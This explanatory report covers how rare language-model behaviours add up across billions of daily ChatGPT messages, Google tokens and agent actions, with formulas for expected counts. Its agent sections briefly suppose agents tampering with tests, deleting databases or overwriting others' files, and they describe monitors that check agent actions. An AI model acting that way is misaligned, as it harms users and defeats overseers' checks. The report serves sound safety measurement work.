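# How Often Rare AI Behaviours Occur at Deployment Scale: Usage Volumes and Expected Event Counts

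## From a probability per response to events per day

Developers test each new large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before releasing it. They typically use hundreds or thousands of inputs, and occasionally a million or so. After release, a popular model answers billions of messages, so a behaviour too rare to turn up in any test can still happen every day.

In July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day (OpenAI, 2025). If each message gets one response, a behaviour that appears in one response per billion should occur about 2.5 times a day on average. A test of a million responses has roughly a one in a thousand chance of showing it even once. We call a day of exactly 2.5 billion responses the *reference day* and use it to compare probabilities, not to estimate current traffic.

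Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave safely throughout a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. Much larger tests reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays real conversations with an unreleased model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the company does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On the reference day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 12,500 times.

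### Why the same message can get different answers

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A random choice weighted by those probabilities, called *sampling*, then determines the next token, so two people who type the same question will often get different replies. The process repeats until the *response*, the whole reply to one user message, is complete. A response may be hundreds of tokens long, and an unlikely choice at any of them can lead to unusual text.

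Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the same request can still produce different replies. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent a model the same request, for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences arose from changes in server load. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which its chips add numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ very slightly. That can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. When the engineers rewrote the calculation so that load no longer affected the result,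 all 1,000 texts were identical.

So a single response without the behaviour is weak evidence that an input won't produce it. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of an input as the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour. If saying "New York City" were the behaviour, the Feynman request would have an elicitation probability of about 8 in 1,000, and anyone who tried the request once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

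An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands it writes. The software returns the results to the model, which then chooses its next step. An *action* is a step that affects something outside the model's own text, such as editing a file or running a program. An *episode*, or trajectory, is the full run of reasoning, actions and results on one task. Since a behaviour might belong to a response, an action or an episode, we use *draw* to mean one occasion on which a model produces an output that could show the behaviour, and we always specify the kind of output.

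### The expected count and the chance of at least one event

Let N be the number of draws and p the average probability that a draw shows the behaviour. The expected count is

**N × p**

To see why, we can score each draw 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it does not. The average score of a draw is the probability that the behaviour appears. The number of events is the sum of the scores, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, whether or not the draws are independent. The expected count is therefore correct even if one event makes the next more likely.

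The chance of seeing at least one event does need that assumption. A single draw passes without an event with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, meaning that the outcome of one leaves the chances for the others unchanged, these probabilities multiply, and N draws in a row pass without an event with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

**1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)**

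The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p when p is small. For a one-in-a-billion behaviour on the reference day, the exact and approximate probabilities differ only around the tenth decimal place. The approximate formula is also easy to remember because it depends only on the expected count. An expected count of 1 gives a 63% chance of at least one event, and an expected count of 3 gives 95%.

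| Probability per response (p) | Expected events on the reference day | Average spacing | Chance of at least one that day | Chance of at least one in a year of such days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 2,500 | 35 seconds | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 2.5 | 10 hours | 92% | practically 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ (one in ten billion) | 0.25 | 4 days | 22% | practically 100% |
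| 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) | 0.0025 | 400 days | 0.25% | 60% |

The expected count is an average, and the actual count varies from day to day. With independent draws and an expected count of 2.5, about 8% of days would have no events and about 11% would have five or more. Without independence, the variation can be far greater. If a shared fault caused 2,500 events on one day in a thousand and none on the others, the expected count would still be 2.5 a day, but the chance of at least one event on a given day would be 0.1% instead of 92%.

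Rare events become likely given enough trials, a principle statisticians call the law of truly large numbers. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* traces it to Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, who in 1989 defined a surprise as a one-in-a-million event and expected close to 100,000 surprises a year in the United States. One trial per person per day gives about that number, since 250 million people would have about 91 billion trials a year, and a millionth of those is 91,000.

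A large number of responses makes a rare behaviour likely to appear only if its p is not extremely small, so the popular version of the law, that anything will happen given enough tries, is an overstatement. A century of reference days contains about 9 × 10¹³ responses. A behaviour with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ per response would have less than one chance in a million of appearing in that time. A model's vocabulary permits an astronomical number of possible texts, and nearly all of them are at least this improbable.

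### Averaging p over real inputs

Elicitation probabilities vary widely between inputs. A request for instructions for making chlorine gas is more likely to get a dangerous answer than a request for a pancake recipe. The p in N × p is the average of these probabilities over the inputs that users actually send, with each kind of input weighted by its share of traffic.

Suppose one message in a million is of an odd type with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and every other message has an elicitation probability of zero. Then p is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁹. The reference day's 2.5 billion messages include 2,500 of the odd type, which produce 2.5 events on average. A tester whose prompts leave out the odd type will never see the behaviour, however many prompts she runs. Another tester, who uses only the odd type, will measure a rate of one in a thousand. If he multiplies that by 2.5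 billion, he will predict 2.5 million events a day, a million times too many.

Jones and colleagues let the probability vary between inputs. Their formula for the probability of at least one event is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of the i-th input. When every pᵢ is small, this gives nearly the same answer as the shorter formula with the average p. When a few are large, the shorter formula gives too low a probability for that set of inputs. For example, a single input that is certain to produce the behaviour makes an event certain, even if it barely changes the average.

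Many safety tests deliberately resemble the second tester's collection. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replay method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the usual prompts as a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", made up of handcrafted, synthetic or adversarial examples that evaluators pick because they are likely to cause failures. Such prompts are useful for finding failures, but the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of p. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards 92% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and the overwhelming majority of the 2.5 billion daily messages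 have nothing to do with a mental health crisis. Multiplying the 8% failure rate by 2.5 billion would therefore give a meaningless figure of 200 million bad responses a day.

A usable p comes from sampling the traffic itself. Williams and colleagues picked user messages uniformly at random from ChatGPT conversations, kept the conversation up to that point, had the new model write the next reply, and graded only that reply. They report rates per 100,000 responses ("assistant turns"), so a rate of 1 per 100,000 means 25,000 events on the reference day. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to let the company use their data, and they studied only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, so applying their rates to all 2.5 billion responses assumes that the rest of the traffic is similar.

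The probability p therefore depends on the users and the product as well as the model. The same model has a different p among programmers than among people who use it for company, and a product change can change p even if the model stays the same.

### Matching the units

N and p have to use the same unit, so a rate per response should be multiplied by a number of responses, and a rate per user by a number of users. It is easy to mismatch them when using published figures, because companies often report the same phenomenon in more than one unit.

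The mental health figures from OpenAI are a good example. The company estimated that possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania appear among around 0.07% of the users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. Someone who wants a daily count of such messages, and who picks up the 0.07%, will calculate

0.07% × 2.5 billion = 1.75 million messages a day.

The correct calculation uses the rate per message:

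0.01% × 2.5 billion = 250,000 messages a day.

Applying the 0.07% to messages gives an answer seven times too large. Presumably a user is counted in the weekly figure because of one or a few messages, while most of that user's messages are ordinary. If these users write about as much as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows the signs. The 0.07% applies to the number of people who use ChatGPT in a week. For a round 500 million users, that gives 350,000 a week, which is a count of people, not messages.

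There is also no standard factor for converting a rate per user into a rate per message. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, OpenAI gives 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages, a ratio of five. Its figures on suicide are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but this ratio of three is of very little use for conversion because the two figures use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Rounding adds further uncertainty. A share reported as 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the 250,000 messages could be anywhere from 125,000 to 375,000.

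These are all counts of user messages. Counting model failures would require multiplying again by the share of replies to those messages that fall short.

The expected count also depends on whether a failure rate is per response, per conversation or per agent episode. OpenAI remarks that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a million samples. If conversations averaged five responses, the reference day's 2.5 billion responses would make up 500 million conversations, and the expected number of failures would be 50. Misreading the rate as one per ten million responses would give 250. For agents the discrepancy can be much larger, because a single episode may depend on hundreds of tool calls and the probability of failure accumulates over them.

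Estimating how often a real behaviour occurs therefore requires evidence on the number of draws, in a stated unit, and on the size of p in that same unit, averaged over the inputs people send. It also requires checking whether the product of the two describes what happens, because an average of 2.5 events a day can mean a few events on most days or, as with the shared fault, no events for years and then thousands at once.

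## What companies report about messages and tokens served

OpenAI has counted the messages that people send to ChatGPT, which is close to the number of responses, while Google counts the tokens that its models process. Token counts are much harder to convert to N, the number of draws, because one response can involve a few hundred tokens or a few hundred thousand.

### Messages sent to ChatGPT

The most exact figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard University. The researchers had daily message totals for every consumer plan (Free, Plus and Pro) since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In the week to 26 June 2024, people on those plans sent an average of 451 million messages a day. A year later the average was 2,627 million, nearly six times as many.

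The paper also gives a rounder figure for July 2025 of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, which is 2.57 billion a day, or about 26 a week per user. This is probably not independent support for the figure of 2.5 billion on the reference day. The paper cites press reports for it, and seven times 2.5 billion is 17.5 billion, so the weekly figure may just be the daily one multiplied by seven and rounded up. The June average is a better check because it comes from OpenAI's own records.

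Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year* quotes a CNBC report from early August 2025, in which OpenAI put daily user messages above 3 billion. Three billion is 14% more than the June average and 20% more than the July figure. Growth could explain the whole difference, because at the average pace of the previous twelve months, 2,627 million messages a day in late June would have become about 3.2 billion by 4 August.

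The two counts may also cover different customers. Chatterji and colleagues left out the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. CNBC's 700 million users include people on such plans, and the 3 billion messages may include theirs. If that were the only reason for the gap, these customers would send roughly 370 million messages a day, an eighth of the total. The definitions may differ too. Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*, an article on the same announcement, reports that daily "prompts" rose from about 1 billion to about 2.5 billion and, separately, that there were more than 3 billion daily "messages". It gives no date for the 1 billion, but with steady percentage growth between the two June averages, the daily message count would pass 1.09 billion in late December 2024.

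| Date | Messages to ChatGPT | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 451 million a day | Consumer plans, seven-day average | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Undated, probably late 2024 | About 1 billion a day | Prompts, plans not stated | Maginative |
| June 2025 | 2,627 million a day | Consumer plans, seven-day average | Chatterji and colleagues |
| July 2025 | More than 2.5 billion a day | Prompts, used here for the reference day | OpenAI |
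| July 2025 | 18 billion a week (2.57 billion a day) | Messages from 700 million users | Chatterji and colleagues, citing press reports |
| August 2025 | More than 3 billion a day | User messages, plans not stated | CNBC, quoted by Slashdot |

The disagreement hardly matters for expected counts. Using 3 billion messages instead of 2.5 billion raises them by 20%, and an estimate of a very small probability is likely to have a larger error than that.

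The subject of a message matters more, because many behaviours can occur only when a particular subject comes up. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. On the reference day, those shares would be 105 million, 47.5 million and 10 million messages. A failure that occurs only in responses about relationships and personal reflection, and in one in a billion of those, would therefore happen about once every three weeks.

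### From 700 million weekly users to 1.2 billion

The OpenAI announcements that made news in 2026 gave user counts. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February and more than 1.2 billion in December. OpenAI had already announced the 1.2 billion at its developer conference in September, according to Denar's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*. The "1 billion active users" that the company announced in July is not comparable with these figures because it covers all of OpenAI's products, including the programming tool Codex, according to Business Novinite's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители*.

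If messages had grown exactly in line with weekly users since July 2025, ChatGPT would have been receiving

2.5 billion × (1.2 billion ÷ 700 million) ≈ 4.3 billion messages a day

by September 2026. This assumes that the average user still sends about 25 messages a week, and that average has probably risen. It rose before: in the year to mid-2025 messages grew 5.8-fold while weekly users grew a little more than fourfold, so messages per user went up by as much as 45%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often over time. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布其 AI 模型触达全球超 10 亿活跃用户和 200 万家企业* (2026) relays the company's estimate of the size of the effect, which is that people send about 50% more messages a day six weeks after signing up.

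That last figure is also a reason for caution. If people send fewer messages when they are new, a service that adds 500 million users in fourteen months always has many light users, who pull the average down.

If messages per user had risen by 50% since July 2025, the estimate would be 6.4 billion a day. Starting from 3 billion instead of 2.5 billion gives 5.1 billion with no rise per user and 7.7 billion with that 50% rise. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is between 4 and 8 billion messages a day, so the expected counts for the reference day are probably too low for current ChatGPT traffic by a factor of about two or three.

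The measurement company Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans send to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while the share of Google's assistant, Gemini, rose from 17% to 30% (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). If ChatGPT also had half of the worldwide traffic, the seven assistants together would receive between 8 and 16 billion messages a day. This figure is rough because ChatGPT's share may be quite different outside the US, and Comscore did not publish panel sizes or margins of error.

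User counts are a poor way to fill the gap. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, and TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Meta claimed more than 1 billion monthly users for its own assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24 warns that these numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts, so multiplying a billion monthly users by ChatGPT's 26 messages a week would almost certainly overestimate the total.

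### Tokens processed by Google

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company had been processing 9.7 trillion tokens a month "across our surfaces" two years earlier and roughly 480 trillion one year earlier, and was now processing over 3.2 quadrillion, or 3.2 × 10¹⁵ (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives monthly totals of 980 trillion for June 2025 and more than 1.3 quadrillion for that October.

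A second series covers only Google's APIs (application programming interfaces), which other companies' software uses to send requests to Google's models. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025. Pichai reported 10 billion for the fourth quarter and more than 16 billion for the first quarter of 2026 in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), then about 22 billion in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). By the end of October 2026 the rate was nearly 32 billion a minute, more than four times the level of a year before. The table's daily totals column converts both series to the same unit.

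| Period | Tokens, as stated | Tokens per day | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 trillion | All Google "surfaces" | Pichai |
| May 2025 | About 480 trillion a month | 15 trillion | All Google "surfaces" | Pichai |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 33 trillion | AI products and interfaces | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | Over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 42 trillion | AI products and interfaces | The Decoder |
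| May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 103 trillion | All Google "surfaces" | Pichai |
| Third quarter 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 trillion | Customers' direct API use | Google |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 10 billion a minute | 14 trillion | Customers' direct API use | Pichai |
| First quarter 2026 | Over 16 billion a minute | 23 trillion | Customers' direct API use | Pichai |
| May 2026 | About 19 billion a minute | 27 trillion | Model APIs | Pichai |
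| Second quarter 2026 | About 22 billion a minute | 32 trillion | Model APIs | Pichai |
| Third quarter 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 trillion | APIs for Google's own models | Rijo |

If the monthly totals include API traffic, as The Decoder's description suggests, the API share was about a quarter both in autumn 2025 (10 of 42 trillion tokens a day) and in May 2026 (27 of 103 trillion). The other three quarters would come mainly from Google's own products. If the share stayed at a quarter, the API figure for October 2026 implies a total of about 5.5 quadrillion tokens a month.

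Pichai said in May that Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. That would be about 3% of Google's daily total, if that total includes internal use.

### What a token total includes

Providers count both the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Google, for instance, charges API customers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026).

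In a chat, the input grows with every turn because the software normally resends the whole conversation to the model each time. Suppose a user writes ten messages of 50 tokens each and gets ten replies of 300 tokens each. The finished conversation is 3,500 tokens long, but the model processes 50 input tokens for its first reply, 400 for its second and 3,200 for its tenth, which adds up to 16,250 across all ten replies. With 3,000 tokens of output, the total is 19,250, or nearly 2,000 tokens for each 300-token reply.

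Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps also consist of tokens, though the user may never see them. If the model in the example wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each of its ten responses, the total would roughly double to 39,250 tokens, but the number of responses would stay the same.

Other tokens come from model calls that users didn't deliberately request. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, many of whom had only typed a search. Agents also add calls. Network World's *Google transforms its data center architecture for agent era* quotes Mark Lohmeyer, a Google vice president, as expecting them to make up to 100 times as many model calls as workloads without agents. The token counts probably also include images, audio and video, which Google does not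 list separately, according to The Decoder.

For these reasons, The Decoder calls the 1.3 quadrillion figure "mostly window dressing" and argues that it measures computing effort rather than how much people use the products. It cites an analysis in which the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Google's monthly total rose 49-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. If every request had become 17 times longer, the number of requests would only have about tripled. The average increase in tokens per request must have been smaller, since Google did not move all its traffic to one reasoning model, but nobody outside the company can say how much smaller.

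In the following year, however, use of at least one major Google product grew about as fast as the token total. Between May 2025 and May 2026, total tokens rose nearly sevenfold, and Pichai says that daily requests to the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold. Tokens per request may still have changed across the company, since the app is only one of Google's products. The app's monthly users went from 400 million to 900 million in that year, so requests per user roughly tripled. An estimate of the app's traffic based on user growth alone would have been too low by a factor of about three, and the 4.3 billion estimate for ChatGPT could be off by as much.

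The Decoder is right that a token total is a bad measure of how many people got an answer. But some of the extra computation matters for rare behaviours. A model samples its hidden reasoning tokens too, so a long stretch of reasoning has more chances to produce something odd than a short reply does. If N is the number of responses, p has to account for those chances, so it may be higher for a reasoning model. Input tokens add no such chances because the model only reads them, although they affect what it writes.

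### From tokens to requests

A total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens in a 31-day month is 1.03 × 10¹⁴ tokens a day. Dividing this by an assumed average number of tokens per request gives the number of requests a day. A request is one call to a model together with the output it returns.

| Assumed tokens per request | Requests per day | Compared with the reference day | Expected events per day at one in a billion |
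|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 100 billion | 40 times | 100 |
| 10,000 | About 10 billion | 4 times | 10 |
| 100,000 | About 1 billion | 0.4 times | 1 |

The first row fits a short exchange without reasoning. The second would fit a request with a long document or a lot of reasoning, and the third would fit an agent that rereads a large amount of code at each step. Even the third is well below the maximum, since Gemini 4 Neon accepts up to 1 million tokens at once. The true average depends on the mix of requests, and a small share of very long ones can raise it a lot. If 99% of requests took 1,000 tokens and 1% took 1 million, the average would be about 11,000.

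The number of users helps to rule out some values. At 100 billion requests a day, Google's models would handle 40 a day for every monthly user of AI Overviews. People do not search that often, so either the average request is much longer than 1,000 tokens or software generates most of the requests. Ten billion a day would be four per user, which is more plausible. But about a quarter of the tokens seem to come through the APIs, where a single program can send millions of requests.

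An accurate count of requests could still be the wrong N, because some requests cannot produce the behaviour being measured. For example, a call that produces only a label or a search query for another program to use cannot result in dangerous advice to a user.

Google reports counts of outputs or requests for a few products, so no conversion is needed. Its Nano Banana models had generated more than 50 billion images by May 2026, so a flaw that spoiled one image in a billion would have appeared about 50 times. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports that Gemini models produced more than 1.5 billion pieces of advertising material in the third quarter of 2026, about 16 million a day. It also reports more than 50 billion visual searches a month, or 1.7 billion a day. If a generative model answers each one, this feature alone would account for two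 thirds of a reference day.

### How a few customers shape the total

Much of the API traffic comes from a small number of large customers. In April 2026, Pichai said that 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens over the previous twelve months, and that 35 had reached 10 trillion. By July, nearly 500 had passed 1 trillion, and more than 2,000 enterprises had passed 100 billion. At that time, more than 9 million developers were building with Google's models each month.

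These thresholds give a minimum for the biggest customers' share of tokens. If 35 customers used 10 trillion tokens each, 465 used 1 trillion each and another 1,500 used 100 billion each, the total would be 965 trillion tokens in a year. At the quarterly rates in the table, the APIs processed about 7.2 quadrillion tokens between July 2025 and June 2026. So if these customers' tokens all went through the APIs, about 2,000 organisations accounted for at least 13% of the volume. Their real share must be higher, probably much higher, since the calculation assumes every customer used only the minimum for its band.

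At 10,000 tokens per request, a customer that processes 1 trillion tokens a year makes 100 million requests. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million per request would occur about 100 times a year at that customer. Pichai also said in May that "top companies" process about 1 trillion tokens a day. On the same assumptions, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day at such a company.

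Concentration also affects p. A business that builds a product on a language model usually puts the same instructions at the start of every request. If some wording in those instructions makes a strange response more likely, the customer sends that wording millions of times, while other customers may never send it. The average p for the whole API can therefore change when one large customer edits its instructions. No single user has this much influence on ChatGPT's consumer traffic, which comes from hundreds of millions of people who each write their own messages, although Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 send nearly half of all messages from adults.

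### What the published figures leave out

A rare behaviour is usually specific to a particular model, but none of the message totals for ChatGPT is broken down by model. For example, Williams and colleagues measured rates on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, and the matching N is an unknown part of the 2.5 billion messages.

Google has given one figure of this kind. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched on 18 November 2026, had processed 100 trillion API tokens by 4 December, or about 6 trillion a day. The AI search company Perplexity used 157 billion Neon tokens on 4 December, around 2.5% of that daily average. The total excludes Neon's use in Google's own apps, and it is a count of tokens. It could represent 100 billion requests if the average request took 1,000 tokens, or 10 billion if it took 10,000.

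In his statements of April, May and July 2026, Pichai did not give the number of API requests or divide the tokens into input, reasoning and visible output. For the Gemini app, he gave the growth in daily requests but not their number, and Rijo notes that Alphabet's third-quarter results contain no figure for the app's daily use. The number of API requests would be the most useful addition because it would replace the tenfold guess about length with a count. A split between input and output would also help. If 90% of the 10¹⁴ daily tokens were input, Google's models would write about 10¹³ tokens a day, enough for 33 billion replies of 300 tokens or 5 billion replies of 2,000.

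## Agents: how many actions they take and how probability accumulates

One instruction to an agent can lead to hundreds of actions, because the model chooses a new action after each result. Counting only user messages therefore misses most of the chances for a rare behaviour to occur. To estimate how often agents do something rare, we need the number of episodes, the number of actions per episode, and the probability that an action shows the behaviour.

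### How many agents there are and how much they do

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that the company counted more than a billion agent decisions that month. A billion decisions in 31 days is about 32 million a day, or one every 80 seconds per agent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, so a "decision" is probably one action. If so, agents on the platform take about 1.3% as many actions per day as there are responses in the reference day. A behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance per action would occur there about once a month.

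These reports don't give the number of episodes, and it is hard to work out from the monitoring figures. Mint says a second monitor, which reads the agents' records afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) says this monitor flags one to two cases per 1,000. If a "case" is a transcript, the monitor reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A week's 226 million decisions would then average only two to five per transcript, too few for whole research tasks. Perhaps a transcript is a fragment of an episode, or the second monitor covers more than the main platform.

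The length of an exchange is clearer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A user prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, which suggests roughly 40 actions per session. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users made most of the detailed decisions and about 16 when they left most of the planning to Claude.

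The sample leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Episodes without a person may well be longer, since the agent has nobody to stop and consult. OpenAI mentions that a single episode can involve hundreds of tool calls, but that figure is not an average. For its work on simulating deployment, OpenAI used 120,000 trajectories from its employees' agents. If each trajectory had 300 tool calls, the total would be 36 million.

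Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million public contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub to coding agents, 77% of them to Claude Code. The total includes both commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). An agent may take dozens of actions before it produces either, so the total is a poor guide to how many actions agents take.

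Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from the company's public API. Nearly half were for software engineering, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so the sample does not show how long agent sessions last.

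### From one action to a day's total

Let q be the chance that one action shows the behaviour and k the number of actions in an episode. As with responses, if q is the same for every action and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one event is

**1 − (1 − q)^k**

which is very close to k × q when that product is much smaller than 1.

As an illustration, suppose that q is one in a million and an episode has 300 actions. The chance per episode is then 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, and a tester who ran 1,000 episodes would have only a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour at all. If agents completed 10 million such episodes a day, the expected total would be

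10 million × 300 × 10⁻⁶ = 3,000 events a day.

The 10 million figure is invented. It implies 3 billion actions a day, which is slightly more than the number of responses on the reference day and about 90 times the number of daily decisions on Anthropic's internal platform.

Episodes vary in length, so the general formula is

**expected total = number of episodes × mean actions per episode × q**

The mean is the right average to use because, unlike the median, it gives the total number of actions when multiplied by the number of episodes. Suppose that 99% of the 10 million episodes have 10 actions and 1% have 3,000. The median is 10, but the mean is 39.9. If q is one in a million, the expected total is 399 events a day, 300 of them from the long episodes, whereas using the median would give an estimate of 100.

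Claude Code's turns, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, also have a long tail. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, about 60 times the median. Time is an imperfect measure of actions, but if longer turns contain proportionately more actions, the total number of chances for a rare behaviour to occur can grow while the median stays the same.

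Published averages of agent activity can understate the total number of actions. Anthropic reports about 5 actions per prompt in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones, and its chart of this comparison marks geometric means. A few very long chains raise a geometric mean much less than an arithmetic mean, so multiplying the geometric mean by the number of prompts would give too low a total.

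When a behaviour is common, the number of events can be much larger than the number of episodes affected. If q were 1% in the example with two lengths, episodes would average 0.4 events, but only about 10% of episodes would have any. Each long episode would have about 30 events. For a rare behaviour the two numbers are almost equal, because hardly any episode has a second event.

### Counting only the actions that offer an opportunity

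Many of an agent's actions give no opportunity for the behaviour in question. An agent cannot delete a database in a step that only reads a file, and it can tamper with a test only if there is one. The *effective number of draws* is the number of occasions on which the behaviour could occur.

Suppose only one action in a hundred offers an opportunity for the behaviour, and the one-in-a-million chance applies to each opportunity. An episode of 300 actions then has three opportunities.

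| Illustrative case, 10 million episodes of 300 actions a day | Effective draws per day | Chance per episode | Expected events per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action offers an opportunity | 3 billion | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| One action in 100 offers an opportunity | 30 million | 3 in a million | 30 |

The share of irreversible actions in the API sample, 0.8%, is close to the one in a hundred in the example. If it applied to the 3 billion actions, there would be 24 million irreversible actions a day, any of which could be one the user did not want. The 0.8% is an estimate based on Claude's assessment of the actions. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were safety evaluations.

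Researchers should correct for opportunities only once. If they find one event per million actions of all kinds, their rate already accounts for the 99% of actions in which the event could not have happened. N is then all 3 billion actions, and the expected total is 3,000 events. Reducing N to 30 million would be right only if they had divided the events by the number of opportunities, which would have given a rate of one in 10,000.

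An agent's actions may also depend on each other. If an agent decides at the start of an episode that it is allowed to overwrite a colleague's files, it could do so 20 times. All 20 events would result from one decision, so the chance that an episode has any event is much lower than the formula for independent actions gives.

### Is the chance the same at every step?

The formula 1 − (1 − q)^k assumes that an agent's three-hundredth action is as likely to show the behaviour as its first. There are few events to test this assumption on when the misbehaviour is rare. Agents fail at tasks much more often than they misbehave in these ways, and METR, a research organisation, has measured how their success depends on task length.

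METR expresses length as the time a human needs for the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the relation between them. Perhaps a task is a series of subtasks, and the agent must get through all of them. If it has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate falls exponentially with length:

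**S(t) = e^(−λt)**

Here t is the length of the task and λ is the *hazard*, the rate of failure per minute for an agent that has not failed yet. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent that succeeds half the time at one day's work will succeed at two days' work a quarter of the time. The formula also fixes the ratio of the two horizons:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

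This is about a third, because three stretches of work with an 80% success rate each give 0.8³, or 51%.

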